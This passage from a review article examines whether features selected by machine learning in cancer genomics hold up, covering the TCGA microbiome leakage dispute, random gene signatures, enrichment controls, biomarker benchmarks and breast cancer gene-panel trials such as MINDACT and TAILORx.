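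Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero, so the original counts contained nothing for a model to learn. When they ran the original team's code on the normalised versions of those zeros, the models detected a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the models' AUROCs were at least as high as those of the published models.

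Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly what went wrong, but suspect that the normalisation used information about the cancer type. If so, a step meant to prevent confounding introduced leakage.

Some of this remains in dispute. The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). Austin and Korem argued that a reasonable transformation can make an all-zero feature correlate with the disease. In *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025), Salzberg answered that they had misstated his team's case, which described two major errors. Austin and Korem's general point is sound. For example, if an analyst adds 1 to every count and divides by the sample's total, a zero becomes 1/total, which may well differ between cancers. But that value reflects the whole sample, not the virus, so listing the virus as an important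 feature would still mislead a biologist.

Meanwhile, at least a dozen other studies had used the original counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, which recounted the microbes in 5,734 TCGA samples. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026) reports that a journal retracted one of these studies in 2025. Another study's list of 15 microbes for predicting breast cancer survival included *Methanothermus*, which lives in hot vents on the deep-sea floor.

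The error would have been harder to spot in a list of human genes. A deep-sea microbe is clearly out of place in a breast tumour, but nearly every human cell contains every human gene, so no entry on the list would look impossible. Critics would have needed the raw measurements and the processing code even to suspect a problem.

### Random genes that predict survival

A list can also look better than it is because researchers compare it with the wrong baseline. In many cancer studies, researchers find a set of genes that responds to a process in the laboratory, such as wound healing, and show that the activity of those genes predicts how long patients live. They then conclude that the process matters in human cancer. But they calculate the p-value against a baseline of no link to survival.

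Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer*, tried this with three gene sets that have no obvious connection to cancer. One reflected how laughing after a meal affects blood cells, another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and the third showed where on the body a skin cell came from. All three predicted survival in 295 Dutch breast cancer patients.

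Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the signatures (60%) were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors.

The main reason is proliferation, or how fast the tumour's cells divide. Doctors have long known that it predicts survival in breast cancer, and it also affects a large share of all genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from the 1% of genes whose activity in healthy tissue most closely followed that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. In the tumours, 58% of the genes measured correlated significantly with this index.

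A large random set of genes can therefore measure proliferation quite accurately. If each gene has a correlation of r with proliferation and the genes are otherwise independent, the average of k genes has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

With r at 0.2, a single gene is a poor guide, but the average of ten genes has a correlation of 0.54 and the average of 100 has one of 0.90. (Genes that fall when proliferation rises have to count negatively. The method Venet and colleagues used to combine genes can do this automatically.)

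Adjusting the data for the proliferation index removed almost all of the link to survival, for both published and random gene sets. As a check, the same adjustment was repeated with the index shuffled among the patients, and the links remained. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because many other genes also correlate with proliferation.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objects that the three unrelated sets had fairly weak effects, and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a set with a real biological basis will predict survival in several independent groups, and a random set will not. A random set that succeeded by luck would fail in other groups, but one that measures proliferation should work wherever proliferation predicts survival.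 When Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison in a second group of 380 to 393 patients, at most 31% of the published signatures beat the top 5% of random sets.

Another response, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019), reports that most random sets are not significant if researchers use an empirical p-value, the share of random sets that do at least as well as the set being tested. This is nearly true by definition, since only about 5% of random sets can be in the top 5%. The empirical p-value is still a better test for a new signature. For example, *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compared its gene set with 1,000 random sets of the same size. The set passed narrowly in breast cancer (p = 0.038) and colon cancer (p = 0.035), and more clearly in lung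 cancer (p = 0.001).

A signature that measures proliferation can still be useful in a clinic, but it reveals very little about whether wound healing drives breast cancer.

### Sensible pathways from an untrained network

Researchers often use enrichment analysis to check whether a gene list makes biological sense. They count how many of the selected genes belong to a known set, such as a pathway, and compare that with the number expected by chance. If a study selects 100 of 20,000 genes, a pathway of 200 genes should contribute about one, so finding eight would look convincing. The usual calculation assumes that every gene had the same chance of selection, which is rarely true when genes are selected by a network's scores.

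*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) examined a network trained on 60,660 gene features from TCGA tumours. The network classified tumours into 33 types with 93.1% accuracy. Gradient times input gave high scores to well-known markers, including KLK3 for the prostate, ALB for the liver and TG for the thyroid. The top genes matched 54 known gene sets at an FDR of 5%, of which about three would normally be expected to be false. But random genes with similar activity levels matched 14.9 sets on average, so the usual calculation greatly underestimated the number of false matches.

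Even 54 matches against 14.9 is weak evidence that the scores reflect anything the network learned. Grundy also scored the genes using untrained networks with random weights, and ranked them by average activity without any network. Both rankings matched more gene sets than the random genes did, and the matches suited the tissue each tumour came from. This is probably because gradient times input multiplies each gene's gradient by its activity. Liver cells make so much albumin RNA that ALB, the albumin gene, can score highly under almost any weights.

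A different test did distinguish the trained network. Grundy replaced the values of the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the correct type's lead over the others fell in the network's raw scores.

| How the ten genes were ranked | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Gradient times input or similar, untrained network | 19.9 |
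| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Saliency, trained network | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings clearly did better than the controls, but the untrained network's ranking still had about 70% of the effect of gradient times input. A large fall is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless it is compared with the fall for an untrained network. The result for saliency is surprising because saliency did so well in Reynolds and Pan's test with planted variants. One possible explanation is that saliency ignores how active a gene is, so it can favour barely active genes, and replacing their values changes little.

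The lists were also unstable. Their mean Jaccard index was 0.20 between different versions of the model and 0.23 between different random starts, so two lists of equal length would typically share a little over a third of their genes. Most of the matching gene sets related to the organ a tumour came from, not to what made it cancerous. The task required the network to learn the organ of origin, but that is of little use in finding a drug target. A network trained to separate tumours from healthy tissue of the same organ would be more useful for that purpose.

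Networks with the pathways built in still need such controls, because Caranzano and colleagues found that random connections usually predict just as well.

### Controls for each failure

Researchers can run all of these controls on data they already have.

| Possible failure | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Shuffle the outcomes among the patients, then repeat every step from the raw data onwards | The AUROC is clearly above 0.5 |
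| Confounding by hospital, batch or ancestry | Measure performance separately within each hospital, batch or ancestry group | It is much lower than in the pooled data |
| A signal created by data processing | Train the model on processed values that were all identical in the raw data | The model still predicts the outcome |
| A weak comparison | Test 1,000 random gene sets of the same size in the same way | More than 5% do as well as the selected genes |
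| Plausible but uninformative pathways | Repeat the enrichment analysis with an untrained network and with the most active genes, then replace the top-ranked genes from each ranking | The trained network does no better than the controls |

Shuffling the outcomes does not detect confounding, because it breaks the link between the hospital and the disease along with every other link to the disease. A model that relies entirely on recognising the hospital would therefore pass the test.

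The shuffling also has to come before any processing. If Poore and others had shuffled the cancer types after normalising their counts, the models would have performed no better than chance, and the check would have looked reassuring. If they had shuffled before normalising, and the normalisation did use the cancer types, the shuffled groups would have gained characteristic values too, and the models would have "predicted" the randomly assigned cancer types.

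## Which selected features held up in new data

Fewer than 1% of published cancer biomarkers enter clinical practice, according to Li, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*. A feature list can pass every control in the previous section and still fail in new patients, so researchers also need evidence from outside the study that produced it. Most of the evidence on deep networks comes from the easiest test, which is whether a method finds biomarkers that doctors already use. The evidence is more convincing if the features also predict the outcome in an independent cohort (a separately recruited group of people), or if changing them in the laboratory has the expected effect. The most demanding test is a randomised trial in which the features guide treatment.

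### Finding biomarkers that doctors already use

Li and colleagues compared 20 methods, 12 of them deep networks. They treated genes from three public databases of cancer biomarkers as the correct answers, keeping only those backed by approved therapies, professional guidelines or well-powered clinical trials. They tested the methods on five tasks using patient data from TCGA. Three tasks were to separate patients with high and low survival risk in breast, lung and bowel cancer. The other two were to predict which patients would respond to cisplatin for bladder cancer and to temozolomide for a type of brain tumour.

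Every dataset combined gene expression with two of four other measurements: mutations, extra or missing gene copies, methylation, and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes). That gave six combinations for each task, or 30 datasets in all. With five-fold cross-validation, each method had 150 runs, each producing a ranking of genes. The table shows how many of each method's runs ranked at least one accepted biomarker in the top 10 or top 100. The last row shows the number expected if 20,000 genes were ranked at random.

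| Method | Type | Uses known pathways | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepKEGG | Deep network | Yes | 46 | 82 |
| DIABLO | Statistical | No | 45 | 49 |
| DeePathNet (90 runs only) | Deep network | Yes | 44 | 83 |
| MOGLAM | Deep network | No | 40 | 44 |
| GAUDI | Tree-based | No | 36 | 52 |
| Pathformer | Deep network | Yes | 22 | 40 |
| Stabl | Statistical | No | 19 | 61 |
| MOGONET | Deep network | No | 10 | 25 |
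| P-NET | Deep network | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 1 | 6 |

DIABLO selects small sets of features that vary together across the different measurements and with the outcome. It did practically as well as DeepKEGG in the top 10 features, and DeepKEGG did better only in longer lists. A laboratory that can follow up only ten genes therefore has little reason to prefer the neural network.

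P-NET did no better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its sparse connections, which limit how much pathways can influence each other. Its developers also designed it for mutations and gene copy numbers, so including expression data in every run may have hurt its performance. MOGONET, MoAGL-SA and MORE also found few biomarkers. These networks rank genes by ablation, removing one at a time, and as described earlier, removing a gene changes little if another gene carries the same information.

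Almost every method failed on the cisplatin data, which had just 60 patients and one accepted biomarker, the gene ERCC2. Only some ERCC2 mutations disable the DNA repair that protects a tumour from the drug, but the dataset merged all of them into one feature, so no selection method could separate the mutations that disable repair from those that don't.

Li and colleagues also compared the rankings from the five runs on each dataset. Any two runs shared three quarters of their training patients. At the top of the ranking, MOGLAM, Pathformer and DeePathNet were more stable than any of the statistical and tree-based methods, while P-NET, MOGONET and four other networks were less stable than all of those methods. DIABLO ranked genes most consistently overall, but its top genes changed more than those of the most stable networks. Stable rankings weren't always accurate, since MOFA, a statistical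 method with very stable rankings, had a biomarker in its top 100 in only nine runs.

### Does pathway knowledge favour famous genes?

The two networks with the most successes in the top 100 both use known pathways. That may give them an unfair advantage, because accepted biomarkers are among the best-studied genes in cancer, and pathway databases cover well-studied genes most thoroughly. A network that ranks only the genes in its pathways has fewer other genes to rank, so it is more likely to place a biomarker in its top 100 by chance. With 14 biomarkers among 20,000 genes, a random ranking has a 7% chance of placing at least one in its top 100. If the network ranks only 5,000 genes and all 14 biomarkers are among them, the chance rises to about 25%.

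DeePathNet can select only features in its pathways, which do not contain the biomarkers for either drug. More training would not have helped it find them, and Li and colleagues could not score it on those tasks. A laboratory looking for genes that nobody has linked to a disease should be wary of a method with this restriction.

However, a smaller gene list cannot explain DeePathNet's 83 successes in 90 runs, and P-NET and Pathformer gained much less from their pathways. Caranzano and colleagues tested other networks by keeping the same genes but connecting them to random pathways. The same test here would show how much the biological knowledge contributes.

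GAUDI groups patients by their molecular data, without using information on survival or response to treatment, then finds the genes that distinguish the groups. It still ranked an accepted biomarker in its top 10 in 36 runs. Recovering a known biomarker is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what affects these outcomes.

Mutation data probably explain much of this. TP53, one of the breast cancer biomarkers, is the most commonly mutated gene in human cancer, and most methods found it through its mutations. On the breast cancer task, DIABLO and GAUDI each succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, whether the cut-off was 10, 50 or 100 genes, and 15 of the 30 runs included mutation data. Both methods may have succeeded only by finding TP53, which ranking genes by mutation frequency would also have identified.

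Li and colleagues then merged the rankings of the best methods into consensus panels. Their mutation panels for four of the five tasks include TTN, the gene for titin, the largest human protein. Such a long gene collects mutations by chance in many tumours, so its place on the panels is doubtful. The p-values for these panels are below 0.0001, but they measure how well the rankings agree, and several methods can wrongly rank the same gene highly. Li and colleagues present the panels as candidates for further validation.

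DeepKEGG, DeePathNet and MOGLAM ranked lower on simulated data than on real data, while several simple statistical methods ranked higher. Li and colleagues conclude that simulations are too simple to represent real tumours. That criticism is fair, but a simulation has a complete list of correct answers, while the real datasets have only the genes already used in medicine. Some of the difference between the rankings could come from the real benchmark favouring well-known genes.

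### Seventy studies, mostly the same patients

All of those data came from TCGA, so the benchmark could not test whether the genes predict outcomes in an independent cohort. Research on breast cancer subtypes has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies that combined at least two types of molecular data. In 59 of them, researchers trained a model to predict a known subtype. The table shows how many of the 59 reported each kind of check.

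| Check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Scored the features after training | 22 |
| Checked whether the results were biologically plausible, for example through pathway enrichment | 25 |
| Examined the selected biology in an external dataset | 2 |
| Tested whether the explanations were stable, faithful or robust | 1 |
| Tested the complete model in another cohort | 1 |

The last row refers to Moanna, a network trained on METABRIC, a large collection of breast tumours, and tested on TCGA. Some other teams may have run unreported checks. Plausibility was the most common check, but Grundy found that an untrained network can pass it. Only 11 of the 59 studies explicitly kept all learned processing and feature selection within the training data, so leakage could have inflated the results of many of the others.

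Agreement between these studies isn't replication either, because 62 of the 70 used TCGA patients. When several teams select the same gene from the same tumours, their agreement tells us little about whether the gene matters in other people.

The task is also partly circular. In 57 of the 59 studies, the model predicted subtypes like those of PAM50, a test that assigns each tumour to a subtype from the activity of 50 genes. All 57 models received gene expression as input, and no team reported removing the 50 genes or close substitutes for them. ESR1, the oestrogen receptor gene, is one of the 50, so a network may give it a high score only because it is part of the formula that produced the labels.

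A second cohort would not reveal whether a model had only relearned the PAM50 formula, because the cohort's labels would come from the same formula. Researchers could exclude the formula's 50 genes from the model's inputs, or predict an outcome that isn't calculated from gene expression, such as whether the tumour shrinks during treatment. Reproducing PAM50 can still be useful, for example if a laboratory wants to assign subtypes without measuring gene expression.

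### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by Goodfire in January 2026, describes one of the few cases in which researchers took a feature from a deep network and tested it in other people. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining neural networks, worked with Prima Mente. Prima Mente is the company behind Pleiades, a network with seven billion weights that reads DNA and its methylation marks.

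Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on the Pleiades model's internal representations of these fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers split the model's last layer into patterns with a sparse autoencoder. They then used gradients to trace most of the classification to nine of these patterns, all of which correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation.

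The researchers then built a classifier that did not need Pleiades:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 features.
2. They resampled the training patients 100 times and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of the samples.
3. They trained a logistic regression on those 11 features.
4. They tested it on 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing.

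For comparison, they selected features in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

| Features | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Adding fragment length raised the classifier's performance from near chance to a useful level. The poor result for methylation is consistent with *MethConvTransformer* (2026), which notes that methylation findings from blood have been hard to replicate across Alzheimer's cohorts.

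But 25 people are too few to establish much. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so the test does not show that fragment length is the better predictor. The researchers also tried six combinations of features on the same 25 people, which makes the best result look slightly better than it is.

Sample handling is another concern. If blood stands too long before a laboratory separates out the cells, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of their DNA. If the patients' samples waited longer than the controls', fragment length could predict the diagnosis even if it were unrelated to the disease. To reduce such effects, the researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person. Ranking removes changes that affect every region equally, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

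The two cohorts differed in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how researchers collected and sequenced the samples. The signal still appeared in the second cohort, which is some evidence that it did not come only from the way one group handled its samples. The classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which Goodfire sees as a sign that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's. However, a handling problem limited to the Alzheimer's studies would produce the same result. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect confounders and says that validation in larger cohorts is under way.

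Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on a proprietary dataset, according to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, and GEN reports that the company has deployed the network in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. Any outside team with suitable blood samples from patients and controls can check this finding without Pleiades by measuring the same 11 features.

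The type of measurement came from the network, but the 11 features were selected with ordinary statistics. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to detect tumours, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without a network. Still, this is a sensible way to use a network, because the final test is short and readable and doesn't depend on the explanation of the network being right.

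Other Alzheimer's results are harder to count as replications. HiDe-MK's list includes well-established genes, but the search began with regions that earlier studies had found. In April 2026, MIT's Picower Institute announced FINGERS-7B, a model meant to discover biomarkers before symptoms appear, and reported that it made early diagnosis four times more accurate. That figure comes from datasets in the international research network the model is named after.

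### Do gene interactions improve predictions?

Studies of polygenic scores test deep networks on many more people. A standard polygenic score estimates a person's risk of a disease or the size of a trait by adding up their genetic variants, each multiplied by a weight. Anyone can see from the weights which variants count and how much. A deep network lacks that transparency, so it should have another advantage, such as better predictions from interactions between variants.

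Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, compared neural networks with published linear polygenic scores on up to 28 traits in 125,000 UK Biobank participants. They measured accuracy as r², the squared correlation between predicted and actual values. The networks typically reached 93.2% of the linear scores' accuracy with genetic data alone, and 94.9% when both kinds of model also had environmental data.

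The published scores may have drawn on larger studies, but the networks received much of the same information, because Kelemen and colleagues multiplied each variant by its published weight before giving it to the network. A network that only added up these inputs would have roughly reproduced the published score, so training evidently made the predictions worse.

The networks did detect nonlinear patterns, since they were 6.9% more accurate than the same networks with their nonlinear steps switched off. But linkage disequilibrium can create interactions that have no biological meaning. Suppose a harmful variant C, which the study did not measure, occurs only on chromosomes that carry the rare letters of two measured variants, A and B. People with only one of those letters have no extra risk. A and B would then appear to affect risk only in combination, although neither has any effect.

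Kelemen and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported many interactions affecting gene activity. These later turned out to be false positives, because the pairs of variants were proxies for causal variants that the study had not measured. In simulations by Kelemen and colleagues, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones by 3.7% even when the trait had no interactions. A laboratory that planned to edit a pair of variants because a network had detected an interaction between them could waste a lot of work.

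A small gain in accuracy does not rule out real interactions, though. When Kelemen and colleagues simulated a trait that depended entirely on four-way interactions, the nonlinear networks were only about 10% more accurate than the linear ones. Adding up single effects captures most of the variation in such a trait, so interactions could matter in cells yet barely improve predictions.

Other comparisons are mixed, but the differences tend to be small:

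- **Blood proteins.** In *Complex genetic effects linked to plasma protein abundance in the UK Biobank*, a network predicted 51.4% of 2,922 proteins better than a linear model did. The median share of variation explained was 4% for the network and 3% for the linear model.
- **Psychiatric disorders.** *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* found no significant advantage in using a network to combine several risk scores, but saw signs that it might generalise better.
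- **Gene activity.** For *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, researchers retrained a DNA-reading network on data from individual people. It did about as well as linear models, and adding up its scores for single variants gave nearly the same predictions.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Using neural networks in polygenic risk score calculation* (2024) reviewed 11 studies and found that networks had beaten traditional scores in six. Perelygin, Kamelin and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a genetic testing company, argue in *Deep learning captures the effect of epistasis in multifactorial diseases* that networks detect real interactions in obesity, type 1 diabetes and psoriasis. But the strongest genetic signals for type 1 diabetes and psoriasis lie in a part of the genome with unusually strong linkage disequilibrium, where false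 interactions are a particular risk.

Networks may be more useful for estimating the weights in a score. In *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations*, Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson (2025) trained networks to predict a variant's effect from information such as whether the surrounding DNA is open. Larger networks predicted better than small ones only when training accounted fully for the correlations between variants, instead of using the usual simplified statistics. A geneticist could use such a network to set each variant's weight and still inspect the weights.

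### One good gene does not validate a list

Laboratory experiments can show whether changing a feature has an effect, but researchers have usually tested only a few promising examples. Disabling MDM4, one of P-NET's high-scoring genes, weakened prostate cancer cells, yet P-NET did no better than chance in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The cancers and data were different, so the results do not conflict. But confirming one gene is weak evidence for the rest of a list, especially when researchers choose which gene to test after reading about its biology. Likewise, AlphaGenome 2 reproduced a known result for the gene ETS2, but the first AlphaGenome did barely better than chance in the broader test on COVID-19 variants.

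### Gene panels in randomised trials

Short gene panels for breast cancer have advanced much further. After surgery for an early tumour that responds to hormones, most patients receive hormone therapy, and doctors must decide whether to add chemotherapy, which lowers the risk of recurrence for some patients but exposes many others to serious side effects for no benefit.

The MINDACT trial tested whether a 70-gene panel, sold as MammaPrint, could help decide which women with breast cancer should receive chemotherapy. It enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries. Doctors estimated each woman's risk twice, once from clinical information such as tumour size and once from the 70 genes. Women received chemotherapy if both estimates were high and did not if both were low. If the estimates disagreed, the trial assigned women at random to receive chemotherapy or not.

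Piccart, van ’t Veer and colleagues (2021) mainly asked whether women with high clinical but low genetic risk could safely skip chemotherapy. They had decided in advance that the five-year rate of survival without distant metastases had to be clearly above 92%. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* reports a rate of 95.1% (confidence interval 93.1% to 96.6%), so the 70-gene panel met this standard.

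Longer follow-up showed a small benefit from chemotherapy. Among all the randomised women with high clinical and low genetic risk, the eight-year rate of survival without distant metastasis was 92.0% with chemotherapy and 89.4% without it. About 38 women would need chemotherapy for one to benefit. Among those with the most common type of tumour, the difference was 0.2 percentage points in women over 50 and 5.0 points in younger women. The trial was not large enough to settle the effect of age, and Piccart and colleagues suggest that chemotherapy may help younger women partly by suppressing their ovaries.

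The 21-gene test, Oncotype DX, produces a score from 0 to 100. *Unmet Clinical Need* explains that sixteen of its genes are related to cancer and the other five are reference genes. Such tests use reference genes to correct for differences between samples, much as the suppressor gene in the earlier example corrected for degraded blood. A search for drug targets should leave out the reference genes, even though they are necessary for the test.

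The TAILORx trial enrolled 10,273 patients. According to *The clinician’s perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer*, 6,711 of them had scores from 11 to 25, and the trial randomly assigned them to hormone therapy alone or with chemotherapy. Hormone therapy alone was not inferior to the combination. The National Cancer Institute says chemotherapy may still be considered for women of any age with scores above 25, and for those aged 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25.

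ECOG-ACRIN (2022), which ran the trial, confirmed the main result after 12 years. It reported that some younger women still benefited from chemotherapy, but they made up only 7% of the participants. Among women with scores up to 25 who received only hormone therapy, more recurrences happened after the first five years than during them, so a short trial would have missed many.

The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) describes the newest result, from a trial of Prosigna, a 50-gene test based on PAM50, in 4,429 patients. The trial is unrelated to the Oxford cohort also called OPTIMA. Among patients with low scores, 94.8% of those whose treatment included chemotherapy were alive without invasive breast cancer after five years, compared with 93.6% of those whose treatment was guided by the test. The median follow-up was only four years. A public funder provided most of the money, but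 the test's manufacturer contributed about £1.8 million in funding and testing support, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy*.

These trials tested whether doctors can use the panels to decide on chemotherapy. For that purpose, the genes only need to predict outcomes reliably. The trials do not show that the genes drive breast cancer. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that other groups of 70 genes predicted outcomes about as well, and many random sets of genes predict survival because they reflect how fast a tumour grows. A different group of patients would have produced a different list, but this does not matter because the developers fixed each panel before its trial began.

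The trials support only specific uses of these tests. In patients whose cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, a high Oncotype DX score can help predict who will benefit from chemotherapy. An Ontario guideline, *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, found insufficient evidence that a high MammaPrint or Prosigna score does the same for patients at low clinical risk.

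None of these panels came from a deep network, partly because such trials take so long. MINDACT began recruiting in 2007 and published its first results in 2016, while P-NET appeared only in 2021. A panel chosen by a network could go through the same kind of trial, and doctors could use it without the network once its developers had fixed the genes and the formula.
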